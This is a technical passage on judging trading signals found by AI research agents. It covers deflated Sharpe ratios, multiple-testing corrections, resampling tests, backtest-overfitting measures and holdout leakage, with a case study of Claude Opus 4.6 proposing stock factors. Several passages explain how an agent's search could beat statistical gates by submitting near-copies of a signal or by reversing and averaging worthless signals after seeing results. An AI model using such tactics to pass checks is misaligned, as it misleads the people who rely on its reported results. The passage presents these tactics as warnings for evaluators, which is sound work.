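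Near-copies cause the same problem in an agent's search. Take the earlier example of 100 unrelated signals and 100 near-copies of one of them. If all are worthless and the copied signal's Sharpe ratio was close to zero, the spread falls from 0.447 to 0.316, and the bar drops from 1.13 to 0.87 even with the nominal count of 200 trials. A simple defence is to use the larger of the two variances, which puts the bar at 1.24. That is too strict when the trials are all strongly correlated, but it prevents the agent from lowering the bar by submitting copies. When the measured variance is the larger one, it is worth checking whether costs or a few disastrous candidates caused it.

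*Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), a blog post that implements the calculation in code, notes that the formula also assumes the trials' Sharpe ratios are normally distributed. Ratios that trading costs have pushed far below zero do not fit that assumption.

Correlation also affects how to interpret the number of signals that clear SR0. In *VST* (2026), which studies agents that pass trading signals to each other, 47 of 852 candidate portfolios cleared it. If all the portfolios had been worthless and independent, fewer than one would have done so on average. But they were correlated, so one lucky group of similar portfolios could account for many of the 47. The full DSR can't be computed for these portfolios because the records contain only summary Sharpe ratios, not the return series needed to calculate skewness and kurtosis.

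### Serial correlation and volatility clustering

The standard error above assumes that each return is independent of the one before. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2026), in *Sharpe Ratio Inference*, list this among five common mistakes and derive an approximate formula for returns that are both non-normal and serially correlated. skills.sh's *Sharpe Ratio Non-IID Corrections*, a set of public code notes, implements their method. If ρ is the correlation between one return and the next, it multiplies the three terms in the numerator by

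- (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ) for the error in the mean
- (1 + ρ + ρ²) / (1 − ρ²) for the skewness term
- (1 + ρ²) / (1 − ρ²) for the kurtosis term

The first multiplier has the largest effect. At ρ = 0.2 it is 1.5, which raises the hedge fund's standard error from 0.33 to 0.38. The normal formula gives 0.21.

Positive serial correlation is common in the returns of signals that hold thinly traded shares, whose recorded prices lag behind their true value. If ρ is 0.1 for every trial in the worked example, luck produces a wider spread of Sharpe ratios, the bar rises from 1.46 to 1.61, and the DSR falls from 0.89 to 0.78. This is a larger change than in either fat-tail row of the table.

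Volatility clustering, in which calm and turbulent periods each tend to persist, is another departure from independence. López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails*, derive the variance of the Sharpe ratio under GARCH(1,1), a standard model in which today's variance depends on yesterday's variance and yesterday's squared return. They also show that the usual normal theory, with errors proportional to 1/√T, holds only if averages of squared returns converge at that rate. According to KUST Review, Khalifa University's science magazine, the classical method works in some cases, works after a correction in others, and fails when tails are so heavy that some of the quantities in the formula do not exist.

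For daily signals, clustering is often manageable when the kurtosis is finite. It makes the standard deviation harder to estimate, but the formula multiplies that error by the square of the daily Sharpe ratio, which is small. In the worked example, if the kurtosis is 10 and clustering makes the kurtosis term ten times larger, the DSR falls to about 0.85. When the kurtosis does not exist, the sample kurtosis keeps jumping as new extreme returns arrive, and no adjustment based on it is reliable. A researcher can check for this by recomputing the kurtosis without the five most extreme days. If it drops sharply, the DSR is less reliable.

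### The 2026 version of the test

López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd also changed which standard error the test uses, and their working paper, *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, makes the same change. The new PSR computes the standard error at the benchmark ratio instead of the observed one. If the benchmark is zero, the skewness and kurtosis terms disappear, because both are multiplied by the benchmark ratio. Under the new method, the hedge fund's PSR against zero rises from 0.91 to 0.966, and its minimum track record length falls from 35 months to 20. So the new method can be more lenient, even after it allows for serial correlation.

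The change to the DSR is larger. In the code notes' version of the formulas, the new DSR divides by the standard deviation of the best ratio among N worthless trials, instead of the standard error of a single signal's ratio. In the worked example, that standard error is 0.449, while the standard deviation of the best of 1,000 worthless ratios is only about 0.16. The signal with a ratio of 2.0 therefore has a DSR above 0.999 under the new method and 0.89 under the original.

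Direct calculation supports the new method for independent trials. The best of 1,000 worthless signals reaches 2.0 in about 0.4% of searches and exceeds 1.74 in 5% of them. The original DSR requires 2.20, which the best worthless signal would reach in about one search in 2,000. It is stricter because it treats the bar of 1.46 as a level that the signal's true ratio has to exceed. Taken literally, a DSR of 0.89 is the confidence that the true ratio is above 1.46, a much harder condition than being above zero. The higher threshold reduces power. Over five years, a signal with a true ratio of 1.5 has about a 6% chance of measuring above 2.20 and about a 30% chance of measuring above 1.74.

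The original method's extra strictness is useful when trials share luck. If every pair of the 1,000 worthless trials has a correlation of 0.5, the bar falls to 1.03, as calculated earlier, but shared luck can raise every trial's ratio at once without changing the spread between them. The best ratio exceeds 1.6 in about 4% of such searches. With the nominal count and the measured spread, the new method gives a ratio of 1.6 a DSR above 0.999, meaning it would be almost impossible by luck, while the original gives 0.90.

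An agent's trials are correlated, and its later proposals depend on earlier results, so the original DSR is the safer choice for an automatic gate. Failing it doesn't show that a signal is worthless, and a signal that fails it but passes the new version, with a ratio between 1.74 and 2.20 in this example, is a good candidate for testing on more data.

### Whether the selected signal is any good

Both versions of the DSR set their threshold by assuming that every signal in the search is worthless. Beating that threshold is evidence that some signal in the search is real, but it may not be the selected one. Pav raises this objection to tests of that kind in a study of conditional inference, which simulated 105 strategies over four years, with true annual Sharpe ratios spread between −1.1 and 1.1. The strategy with the best measured ratio had a true ratio of zero or less in under 10% of cases.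 In those cases, the standard tests still rejected the hypothesis that all the strategies were worthless far more than 5% of the time. The rejections were correct because other strategies in the set were good.

Pav instead tests the selected signal conditional on its having come first. For independent trials with normal returns, the p-value is the chance that a worthless signal would reach the winner's Sharpe ratio, divided by the chance that it would reach the runner-up's. If the winner has an annualized Sharpe ratio of 2.0 over five years and the runner-up has 1.5, the p-value is 0.01. If the runner-up has 1.9, it is 0.36. The number of trials affects the p-value only by changing the runner-up's ratio.

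The test controls the right error, but it often misses good signals. Given four years of data on 100 strategies that all had a true annual Sharpe ratio of 3.4, it detected that the winner was good only about half the time, because several strategies had nearly equal results. It performed best when only one strategy was good. An agent that keeps refining its best idea produces many near-ties, so the test would also require the correlation between the winner and every other trial. Pav found that a stricter significance level reduced false discoveries more than the choice of test did.

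The size of the edge is a separate question. It is tempting to subtract the bar from the observed ratio and call the rest real, which would leave 0.54 in the worked example. Pav (2026), in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, compared this with several other estimators and recommends against it. The best overall was the James–Stein estimator, which pulls the winner toward the average of all trials:

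estimate = average + (1 − sampling variance / measured variance) × (best − average)

The bracket has a minimum of zero. Suppose the average ratio is zero and the measured spread is 0.6. The sampling variance over five years is 0.2 and the measured variance is 0.36, so the bracket is 0.44 and the estimated true ratio is 0.89. If the measured spread is only 0.447, the bracket and the estimate are both zero. A wider spread lowers the DSR but raises the James–Stein estimate, because James–Stein treats variation beyond sampling error as evidence that some signals really are better than others.

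Pav also checked how well each estimator ranks the winners of different searches, which matters when comparing several agents. Over 60,000 simulations, the rank correlation with the winners' true ratios was 0.76 for James–Stein, 0.62 for subtracting the bar and 0.21 for the raw best ratio. When the strategies' returns were correlated, James–Stein fell to 0.48 and subtracting the bar to 0.44, while the raw best ratio rose to 0.27. When the correlation between returns exceeded 0.75, the raw ratio did better than James–Stein, since picking the best strategy inflates the ratio little when the strategies share nearly all their luck. James–Stein is also a poor choice if there is one good signal among many worthless ones, because it shrinks that signal as much as the others.

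Rej and colleagues question treating a search as a set of separate draws. In their model, a researcher has one valid strategy whose backtest falls short of a threshold, and tweaks it until it passes. A tweak might reverse the positions in a random 5% of the history, and the researcher keeps it only if the backtest improves. Every tweak lowers the true Sharpe ratio. For true ratios of 0.3 to 0.5 and a threshold of 0.7, the backtest ratio ends up about twice the true one. A longer history does not remove this gap, because the researcher keeps tweaking until the strategy passes. An agent told to improve a signal until it reaches a target behaves much like this, so half its backtest ratio is a sensible first estimate of the true one, even when the original idea was sound.

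### What a DSR of 0.95 does not mean

The DSR is one minus an approximate p-value, so the earlier caution about reading p-values applies here. A DSR of 0.95 does not mean that the signal has a 95% chance of making money. The hedge fund's PSR of 0.966 corresponds to a p-value of 0.034. If one fund in ten is skilled, with a true monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.5, a record at least this good has a 36% chance of coming from a fund with no skill.

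The same reasoning can set a threshold when nobody recorded the trials. The researcher guesses what share of the ideas tried were real and how good a real one is, then finds the Sharpe ratio at which no more than 5% of accepted signals would be worthless. For 24 monthly returns with the hedge fund's characteristics and real signals with a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.4, the threshold is about 0.86 if 5% of ideas are real and about 0.5 if half are. The guess about the share of real ideas replaces the trial count used in the DSR and is just as hard to check.

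The DSR also does not measure whether a signal will work in future markets. It concerns the average return over the period tested, and a real edge can disappear once other investors find it. The DSR also does not account for how the agent used earlier results. An agent that combines worthless signals based on which way each one moved in the search data can get a high DSR with very few trials.

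## Correcting a whole batch of signals for multiple testing

The DSR is used to evaluate the best signal from a search. Often an agent returns a whole batch instead, and the user has to decide which signals to keep. The usual approach is to compute a p-value for every signal the agent tested and then apply a threshold that limits either the FWER or the FDR.

### Four procedures on one set of p-values

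Let M be the number of signals tested and α the error rate the user will accept, usually 5%.

- Bonferroni: accept every signal with a p-value of at most α/M.
- Holm: sort the p-values from smallest to largest. Compare the smallest with α/M, the next with α/(M − 1), and so on. Stop at the first failure and accept the signals before it.
- Benjamini–Hochberg (BH): sort the p-values and compare the one in position i with iα/M. Find the last one that passes, and accept it and everything before it.
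- Benjamini–Yekutieli (BY): do the same with iα/(cM), where c = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M.

Bonferroni and Holm keep the FWER at or below α however the signals are correlated. Every signal that passes Bonferroni also passes Holm, and sometimes others do too. BH keeps the FDR at or below α if the tests are independent or positively dependent. BY does so under any dependence, but its thresholds are those of BH divided by c, which is 2.9 for ten tests and 7.5 for a thousand.

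Here are ten signals with five years of data each, two-sided p-values and α = 5%:

| Position | Annual Sharpe ratio | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | BH threshold | BY threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.0008 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.0030 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 0.0058 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.0150 | 0.0051 |
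| 4 | 1.03 | 0.0210 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0200 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 1.01 | 0.0240 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.91 | 0.0410 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.0300 | 0.0102 |
| 7–10 | 0.76 or less | 0.09 or more | all fail | all fail | all fail | all fail |
| Signals accepted | | | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Six signals would pass at 5% with no correction. Under BH, the fourth signal narrowly misses its own threshold but is accepted because the fifth passes. BY accepts fewer signals than Holm here, although the FDR is the more lenient error rate, because the factor c tightens the thresholds by more than the lenient rate loosens them. BY does better when a large share of the batch is strong. In Harvey and Liu's example of six p-values, four of them below 0.014, Bonferroni accepts one signal, Holm two and BY four.

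M must be the total number of trials in the ledger. If the agent tests 1,000 signals but reports only the 60 with p-values below 0.05, setting M = 60 makes the last BH threshold 0.05, so all 60 pass and the correction has no effect. Harvey and Liu's formula for BY has the same weakness because it leaves the largest p-value unadjusted, while the standard version multiplies it by c.

The user also can't pick M after seeing the results. *Source Exclusion in Regime-Gated Forecasting* (2026) audited a set of tests of whether one stock factor forecasts another. At a 1% error rate, two of six reported p-values passed with M = 30, but only one passed with M = 90. The paper concluded that M must be based on the actual history of the analysis.

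Near-copies also cause a problem for BH, because each accepted copy loosens the threshold for the signals ranked after it. Suppose the agent adds 20 near-copies of the top signal in the table, each with a p-value of 0.0008. M rises to 30, and the signal with a p-value of 0.041 moves from position 6 to position 26, where it passes because the threshold is 26 × 0.05 / 30, or 0.043. The FDR is still technically under control, because the accepted copies add to the number of good signals, but they give the user nothing new and let a weaker signal pass. Merging near-copies into one signal before running BH avoids this, provided M still counts every trial.

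BH is a reasonable default after merging. Its guarantee does not cover negatively correlated signals, such as a momentum rule and a reversal rule, so BY is a useful check when a batch contains many of them.

### How many worthless signals to accept

In the earlier example of 1,000 signals, 20 of them real, suppose each real signal has only an 80% chance of reaching a one-sided p-value below 0.05. With five years of data, this means a true annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.1. The 5% threshold then accepts 16 real signals and the 49 worthless ones, so three-quarters of the accepted signals are worthless. Requiring a t-statistic above 3.0 accepts about 1.3 worthless signals and 6 real ones.

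| Rule | Real signals accepted | Worthless signals accepted | Worthless share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided p < 0.05 | 16 | 49 | 75% |
| BH at 20% | about 7 | about 2 | about 20% |
| t > 3.0 | 6 | 1.3 | 18% |
| BH at 5% | about 3 | about 0.2 | about 5% |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 1.6 | 0.05 | 3% |

Bonferroni is very unlikely to accept any worthless signal, but it also rejects more than 18 of the 20 real ones. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the user does with the accepted signals. Suppose the user spreads money equally over them, and their returns are uncorrelated and equally volatile. The worthless signals then add noise without adding return. The combined portfolio has a true Sharpe ratio of about 2.2 under the 5% threshold, 2.5 under t > 3.0 and 1.4 under Bonferroni.

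Trading costs favor a stricter threshold. If the backtests left out costs that take 0.5 off every signal's Sharpe ratio, the 49 worthless signals lose money steadily, and the portfolio's Sharpe ratio falls to −1.8 under the 5% threshold but only to 1.1 under t > 3.0. So FDR control suits a diversified batch, with a stricter rate when signals are expensive to trade. FWER control is better when a single failure would close the fund.

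### The t > 3.0 hurdle and the Sharpe haircut

Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2014) proposed the hurdle of 3.0 for newly discovered stock-return factors in *and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*. The journal version, *and the cross section of expected returns* (2016), starts from 313 papers and calculates how high the hurdle should have been in each year since 1967. The answer depends on the method. According to Chen (2021), in *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true*, their BY calculation required a t-statistic of 2.81 for an FDR of 5% and 3.39 for 1%, while their model that also allowed for unpublished factors required 2.27 and 2.95.

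*What Threshold Should be Applied to Tests of Factor Models?* (Harvey, Sancetta and Zhao, 2026) arrives at a cutoff of at least 3.0 without assuming how many tests were run. It also recommends the local false discovery rate, the probability that a signal with a particular t-statistic is worthless. The ordinary FDR averages over all signals above the hurdle, including the very strong ones. In the example with 20 real signals in 1,000, the average for signals above 3.0 is 18%, but a signal that scores exactly 3.0 has a 38% chance of being worthless. The 38% is the relevant figure for a decision about one marginal signal.

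A fixed hurdle does not adjust for the number of signals tested. *Beyond Prompting* (2026), a paper on a factor-investing agent, uses |t| > 3.0 to account for thousands of implicit tests. If an agent tests 10,000 signals and the same 20 are real, about 13 worthless signals clear a one-sided hurdle of 3.0 alongside the 6 real ones, and the worthless share of the signals that pass rises from 18% to 69%. *Finance Is Not Excused* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2021) argues more generally that with enough trials, no Sharpe ratio is high enough to rule out luck.

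Harvey and Liu's haircut expresses the same correction in units of the Sharpe ratio. It takes four steps:

1. Convert the Sharpe ratio to a t-statistic and a p-value.
2. Adjust the p-value for the number of tests. For N independent tests it becomes 1 − (1 − p)^N.
3. Find the t-statistic that would give the adjusted p-value in a single test.
4. Convert that t-statistic back to a Sharpe ratio.

"Backtesting" (Harvey and Liu) gives the example of a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over twenty years and a p-value of 0.0008. Adjusting for 200 tests raises the p-value to 0.15, which corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 0.32, about 60% lower.

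Harvey and Liu show that halving a backtest's Sharpe ratio, as investors often do, reduces it too much for strong strategies and too little for weak ones. Their adjustment for 100 tests cut the ratio by 9% for a strategy that bought low-risk stocks and had a t-statistic of 7.29, and by 62% for one based on the earnings-to-price ratio, with a t-statistic of 2.99. For the signal in the DSR example, with five years of data and 1,000 trials, the adjustment lowers the Sharpe ratio from 2.0 to about 1.2. A Sharpe ratio of 1.45, the average for the best of 1,000 worthless signals, falls to 0.17.

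The haircut ratio is a restated p-value, so it is a poor forecast of what the signal will earn. The James–Stein estimate in the previous section is closer to a forecast. The haircut calculation is more useful in reverse, to find the minimum return a strategy needs to be significant. With 300 tests, twenty years of data and 10% annual volatility, Harvey and Liu calculate that this minimum is 7.4% a year under their version of BY, against 4.4% for a single test.

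### How many published signals are real

How strict the correction should be depends on the share of real signals among those tried, and economists disagree about that share even for published research. Harvey, Liu and Zhu concluded that most claimed findings in financial economics are likely false. Bailey and López de Prado report that when Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang re-ran 452 published signals, 65% failed to reach a t-statistic of 1.96. With the hurdle raised to 2.78 to allow for multiple testing, 82% failed.

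Chen argues the opposite with a short calculation. A worthless signal has |t| > 2 about 5% of the time. If a third of the signals researchers try have |t| > 2, worthless ones make up at most 5% / 33%, or 15%, of those that pass. Nobody knows what researchers tried, so as a worst case Chen uses 29,000 strategies that a computer built from accounting data without any theory. Of these, 33% had |t| > 2. Chen assumes that researchers guided by theory do at least as well.

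The bound can be tightened from 15% to 9%. About 38.3% of worthless signals should have |t| below 0.5, but only about 21.5% of the 29,000 signals did, so at most 56% of them can be worthless (21.5 / 38.3 = 0.56). Chen reports that two other studies, one by Chen and Zimmermann and the other *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* by Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen, reached estimates of around 10% by a different method. The second study replicated 82.4% of published factors when it measured each factor's return after allowing for its exposure to the overall market.

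Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a false discovery. Harvey, Liu and Zhu counted 158 of 296 published factors as false discoveries because they failed a Bonferroni test. Chen objects that failing a strict test does not make a factor worthless, and that Harvey, Liu and Zhu's own model implies only about 9% of factors with |t| > 2 have a true return of zero. Chen is right that failing the test does not make a factor false, since more than 18 of the 20 real signals in the example above fail Bonferroni.

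Chen's bounds of 15% and 9% weight every stock equally, so tiny and hard-to-trade companies count as much as large ones. Weighting by company size reduces the share of mined strategies with |t| > 2 from 33% to 11% and raises the bounds to 47% and 41%. Hou and colleagues removed the smallest companies, which also helps explain their high failure rate. The size-weighted figures are more relevant to an investor with a lot of money.

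Later returns give better evidence than either argument, because worthless signals earn nothing on average after the sample ends. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026) summarises David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff's study of 97 published predictors, whose returns were 26% lower out of sample and 58% lower after publication. If most of the predictors had been worthless, the first drop should have been much larger. The second drop is harder to interpret, because investors may have read the papers and traded the profits away. Commercial backtests did far worse. Bailey and López de Prado cite a study of exchange-traded funds launched between 1993 and 2014, whose underlying strategies beat the market by about 5% a year before launch but roughly matched it afterwards.

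The newest objection to the data that Chen and others use comes from López de Prado and Fabozzi (2026), who prove in *The False Discovery Rate in Finance* that in-sample statistics alone cannot reveal the FDR when the reported results come from a search. A reported t-statistic of 3 could come from the only test someone ran or be the best of 500. According to *False discovery rate in finance* (2026), a commentator's blog post on the paper, the paper's lower bounds suggest that most reported discoveries are false. The objection is strong against estimates that extrapolate from published t-statistics. It seems weaker against Chen's mined strategies because they include the failures, though whether researchers do better than a mechanical search remains open. Koshiyama and Firoozye (2019), in *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties*, raise the more basic question of whether analysts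 who look at the same data should correct for each other's tests at all.

Someone with an agent's complete ledger, including the failures, does not need to settle this dispute, because Chen's bound applies directly to a fixed batch. In the example with 20 real signals, 65 of 1,000 pass at 5%, so the bound on the share of passing signals that are worthless is 5% / 6.5%, or 77%. The true share is 75%. The bound fails in a closed loop, where later signals build on earlier results and a worthless one may pass far more than 5% of the time.

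### Tests that resample the returns

Bonferroni ignores correlation, so it sets the same threshold for 1,000 unrelated signals as for 1,000 versions of one idea. White's Reality Check, introduced earlier, takes the correlation from the data. Koshiyama and Firoozye set out the steps:

1. Compute each signal's average return above the benchmark, and note the largest.
2. Build an artificial history by drawing blocks of consecutive days at random, using the same days for every signal.
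3. Recompute each signal's average on the artificial history, subtract its original average, and note the largest difference.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or more. The p-value is the share of repeats in which the largest difference exceeds the largest original average.

Subtracting each signal's original average return makes every signal worthless, and resampling the same days for all of them preserves their correlations. For 1,000 unrelated signals over five years, the 5% threshold is a Sharpe ratio of about 1.74, the same as under a one-sided Bonferroni test. The threshold falls to just under 1.6 if every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and to about 1.15 if the signals form ten families of near-copies.

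One weakness of the basic version that matters for an agent's output is that it compares average returns, so one very volatile signal can dominate the maximum. Suppose 100 signals have a daily volatility of 0.6% and one has 3%. The volatile signal's random returns then set the threshold, and the others would need a t-statistic of about 8 to pass, when 3.3 would be enough if every signal had the same volatility. Comparing Sharpe ratios or t-statistics solves this.

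The other weakness is that the Reality Check treats even signals with very poor returns as if their true return were zero. If an agent produces 50 plausible signals and 950 that lose heavily after trading costs, the threshold stays at 1.74, as it would for 1,000 plausible signals. In 2005 the econometrician Peter Hansen proposed the test for superior predictive ability, which corrects both problems. It divides each signal's average return by its standard error, and it does not reset the true return to zero for signals that did very badly. With five years of daily data, the cutoff for doing very badly is a t-statistic of about −2, or an annual Sharpe ratio of about −0.9. If all 950 losing signals fall far enough below it, the threshold drops to about 1.38, the right one for 50 signals.

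Both tests show only whether the best signal beats the benchmark. Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf extended the method to identify which signals do. Their procedure accepts every signal above the Reality Check's threshold, recomputes the threshold from the remaining signals, and repeats until no more pass. Like Holm's procedure, it controls the FWER, but it uses the actual correlations between signals. The gain from repeating is often small. If 200 of 1,000 unrelated signals pass a threshold of 1.74, the threshold for the other 800 is 1.71.

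*False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics* (Harvey and Liu, 2020) uses a double bootstrap, which resamples the data at two levels, to find the t-statistic hurdle that gives a chosen false discovery rate. The method can also set the hurdle by the ratio of missed signals to false ones, which suits a user who can say how much worse one error is than the other.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

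Bailey, Borwein and colleagues took a different approach and tested the act of choosing. Their probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the chance that the signal with the best in-sample record falls below the median of all the signals out of sample. They estimate it by symmetric cross-validation:

1. Put the daily returns of all the signals in a table and cut the history into an even number of equal blocks, such as 16.
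2. Take half the blocks as in-sample data and the other half as out-of-sample data. With 16 blocks there are 12,870 ways to do this.
3. For each split, find the best signal in the in-sample half and its rank in the other half.
4. The PBO is the share of splits in which that signal ranks below the median.

If every signal is worthless and unrelated to the others, the PBO averages 50%, because the in-sample winner's rank in the other half of the data is random. If one real signal with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.5 is tested alongside 99 worthless ones over five years, the PBO averages about 27%. The real signal ranks first in-sample in fewer than half the splits, because over 2.5 years at least one of the 99 worthless signals often beats it by luck.

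Profitable signals can have a high PBO because, as Harvey and Liu point out, the method compares signals only with each other. If 100 unrelated signals are equally profitable, the winner's rank in the other half is random and the PBO is again near 50%. With an agent, a misleadingly low PBO is the greater danger. If the agent revised a signal after reading results for the whole history, that signal has been fitted to both halves of every split, so it will rank well in both and lower the PBO.

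Koshiyama and Firoozye also point out that rearranging the blocks breaks their time order, and that the splits share many blocks, so 12,870 of them contain far less information than 12,870 independent splits would. The PBO is therefore best treated as a rough diagnostic of a fixed batch, without a significance test.

| Procedure | What it tells the user | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Which signals to accept at a given FWER | The p-value of each candidate and the number of trials |
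| Holm, BH, BY | Which signals to accept at a given FWER (Holm) or FDR (BH, BY) | The p-values of all trials |
| Reality Check, Hansen's test | Whether the best signal beats the benchmark | The return series of all trials on the same dates, and a block length |
| Romano–Wolf | Which signals beat the benchmark at a given FWER | The same |
| PBO | Whether picking the best in-sample signal works | The return series of all trials on the same dates, and a number of blocks |

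Even Holm and BH must account for the failed signals, but a user who knows only how many there were can conservatively give each one a p-value of 1. The resampling tests have no such shortcut, so they can't be run from a ledger that stores only summary statistics. They take very little compute, since a thousand resamples of 1,000 signals over 1,260 days require about 1.3 billion additions.

### Corrections after an agent has revised its signals

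All these procedures appear to offer a way to correct for an agent's repeated testing. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in unusual detail in *Can AI Do Financial Research?*. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a small formula language with 66 accounting variables and 24 operators. In each of seven generations, the agent proposed five signals for each of eight pairs of economic themes, such as profitability and investment. Between generations, it saw the t-statistics, Sharpe ratios and portfolio returns and revised its ideas. They tested all 280 proposals on US stocks from 1963 to 2024, excluding the smallest companies.

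A proposal counted as a hit if its t-statistic exceeded 1.96 in the predicted direction. The hit rate was 44% in the first generation, fell to 36% in the second, peaked at 78% in the sixth, and ended at 70%. The highest t-statistic rose from 4.47 to 6.26. Over the whole search, 159 proposals were hits. The researchers also generated 99 simple signals without a language model, and 34% of those were hits.

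The agent's hit rate may have risen because it learned something about companies, or because it learned what had worked in this data set. Both would produce the same curve, so the study cannot separate them. The agent also tended to propose variants of its earlier successes, and a variant of a significant signal is usually significant too. When Liu and colleagues removed near-duplicates and tested the remaining hits against each other within each theme pair, 38 of the 159 survived.

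They then applied the corrections, counting 365 signals, which is close to the agent's 270 valid proposals plus the 99 simple ones:

| Test | Survivors that passed, out of 38 |
|---|---|
| Bonferroni at 5% | 24 |
| Holm at 5% | 25 |
| BY at 5% | 30 |
| Significant return after allowing for five standard factors | 8 |
| Significant after controlling for the ten most similar published signals | 9 |
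| Significant in all seven subperiods and subsamples | 12 |

Liu and colleagues list the Benjamini-Yekutieli (BY) hurdle as a t-statistic of 2.66, but that would apply only if all 365 signals had passed. Thirty-three surviving signals exceed 2.66, but only 30 pass BY, which implies a hurdle near 3.0, about the same as Harvey, Liu and Zhu's.

The multiple-testing corrections removed few signals. Most of the rejected signals failed tests of novelty, which showed that the agent had mostly rebuilt known effects in new forms. A known effect can still be worth trading, but it adds little for someone who already holds the standard factors. Liu and colleagues estimate that about six to nine signals survive the strictest filters.

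They also compared the 38 survivors with 113 placebo signals from a public library. No survivor exceeded the placebos' 95th percentile, a t-statistic of 7.95. They give this result little weight because the placebos include variants of real signals. The comparison may also mix two ways of computing the t-statistic, since at least four survivors have full-period values between 7.99 and 9.94 elsewhere in the study but between 4.35 and 5.49 in the main results.

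Liu and colleagues did not hold back any data for testing. They argue that they are studying the agent's discovery process, and that splitting the sample would weaken the evidence on how the agent reasons and revises. They concede that their corrections do not remove the in-sample problem, and that a sceptical reader should treat the surviving signals as promising candidates. Their argument for using the full sample is fair for a study of behaviour, but it gives no reason to trust the signals. The agent could also have reasoned just as visibly on data from 1963 to 2000, leaving 24 years for a test.

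The tests on subperiods are not out-of-sample, because the agent had already seen results that included those years. Even so, only 16 of the 38 surviving signals were significant after 2010. The average t-statistic fell from 4.64 before 2000 to 3.01 afterwards, whereas the shorter period alone would explain a fall to about 3.8.

No choice of M can fix this, because M is only the number of tests and does not reflect what the agent learned from them. Suppose an agent tests 25 unrelated worthless signals, reverses the ones that lost money, and averages all 25. After the reversals, the signals have a t-statistic of 0.8 on average, and averaging 25 of them multiplies that by five, so the composite has a t-statistic of about 4.0. This clears the Bonferroni hurdle of 3.1 for the 26 trials in the agent's ledger, and even the hurdle of 3.81 for 365 trials. The agent in the study had an operator for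 combining signals and used it often. That does not show that its composites are worthless, but their p-values no longer satisfy the assumptions behind the corrections.

Resampling the finished signals has the same limit. Liu and colleagues shuffled signal values across companies a thousand times, and all 38 surviving signals beat the shuffled versions. But the search had already picked formulas that match the returns in this data set, so this test only confirms that they do. A fair comparison would shuffle the returns first and then run the agent's whole search on them, to see how good its best signals look when there is nothing to find. Sequential FDR rules and e-values can handle proposals that depend on earlier results, but each new p-value or e-value must be valid given what the agent has already seen, so these methods belong with tests on newly arriving data. Liu and colleagues suggest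 freezing the discovery protocol on an early period and evaluating the resulting signals in later years or other markets.

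## What a holdout is worth after the agent has seen its results

A holdout is fully valid as long as its results have not influenced the signal under test. Once information about those results reaches the agent, or anyone else who shapes the search, the holdout loses part of its value. The loss grows with the number of different things the agent could have learned. A single pass or fail removes little of the value, while ten rounds of Sharpe ratios remove nearly all of it. The numbers below assume a five-year holdout with daily returns and a one-sided 5% test.

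### If the agent never sees the result

Suppose an agent runs 1,000 trials on the search data, and a researcher freezes the best signal and tests it once on the holdout. The trials used data from other years, so the holdout returns played no part in the choice. An ordinary test is therefore valid without correcting for the 1,000 trials, and the signal passes if its Sharpe ratio is at least 0.74. If the researcher instead freezes 20 finalists and tests them all on the holdout, the test must correct for 20 signals, and under Bonferroni each one needs a Sharpe ratio of at least 1.26.

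Passing the holdout is evidence that a signal's true Sharpe ratio is above zero, but it is a poor guide to how large that ratio is. Signals with a true ratio of 0.5 pass only by luck, and those that pass have a measured ratio of about 1.0 on average. Failing is not conclusive either, since a signal with a true ratio of 1.0 fails 28% of the time.

The holdout result also must not affect whether the search continues. If a script restarts the agent each time the holdout test fails, the restart feeds the result back into the search, even though the agent never sees a number.

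### A composite that defeats the trial count

Now suppose the agent does see the holdout Sharpe ratio of every signal it submits. It submits 100 worthless signals that are unrelated and equally volatile, reverses the ones that lost money on the holdout, and submits the average of all 100 as its final signal. This is a larger version of the earlier composite of 25 worthless signals.

The absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero averages 0.80 standard deviations. The five-year ratios have a standard deviation of 0.447, so after the reversals they average 0.80 × 0.447, or 0.36. Averaging 100 unrelated signals into a composite raises the expected ratio tenfold, to about 3.6.

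In general, k signals over T years give an expected ratio of 0.80 × √(k/T). The composite's true ratio is zero, because reversing or averaging worthless signals can't create an edge. The measured ratio varies little from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.27.

The trial ledger correctly lists 101 trials. The best Sharpe ratio expected from luck over that many trials is 1.13, and a signal needs about 1.87 for a DSR of 0.95. The composite's DSR is above 0.9999999. Using the measured spread of the trials barely helps, because the composite is an outlier that widens the spread from 0.447 to 0.57, which raises the required ratio only to about 2.2. The ledger would need about four billion trials before the composite's DSR fell below 0.95. Even 20 worthless signals are enough for an average composite to pass.

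Hiding the exact scores does not solve the problem, because the agent used only the sign of each result. If it had weighted the signals by their measured ratios, the composite would have reached about 4.5, so showing only whether each signal made money removes a fifth of the inflation. An agent that can't reverse signals could average the 50 or so winners and still get about 2.5. This can happen without bad intent, since researchers routinely drop signals that failed, flip one that worked backwards and blend the rest.

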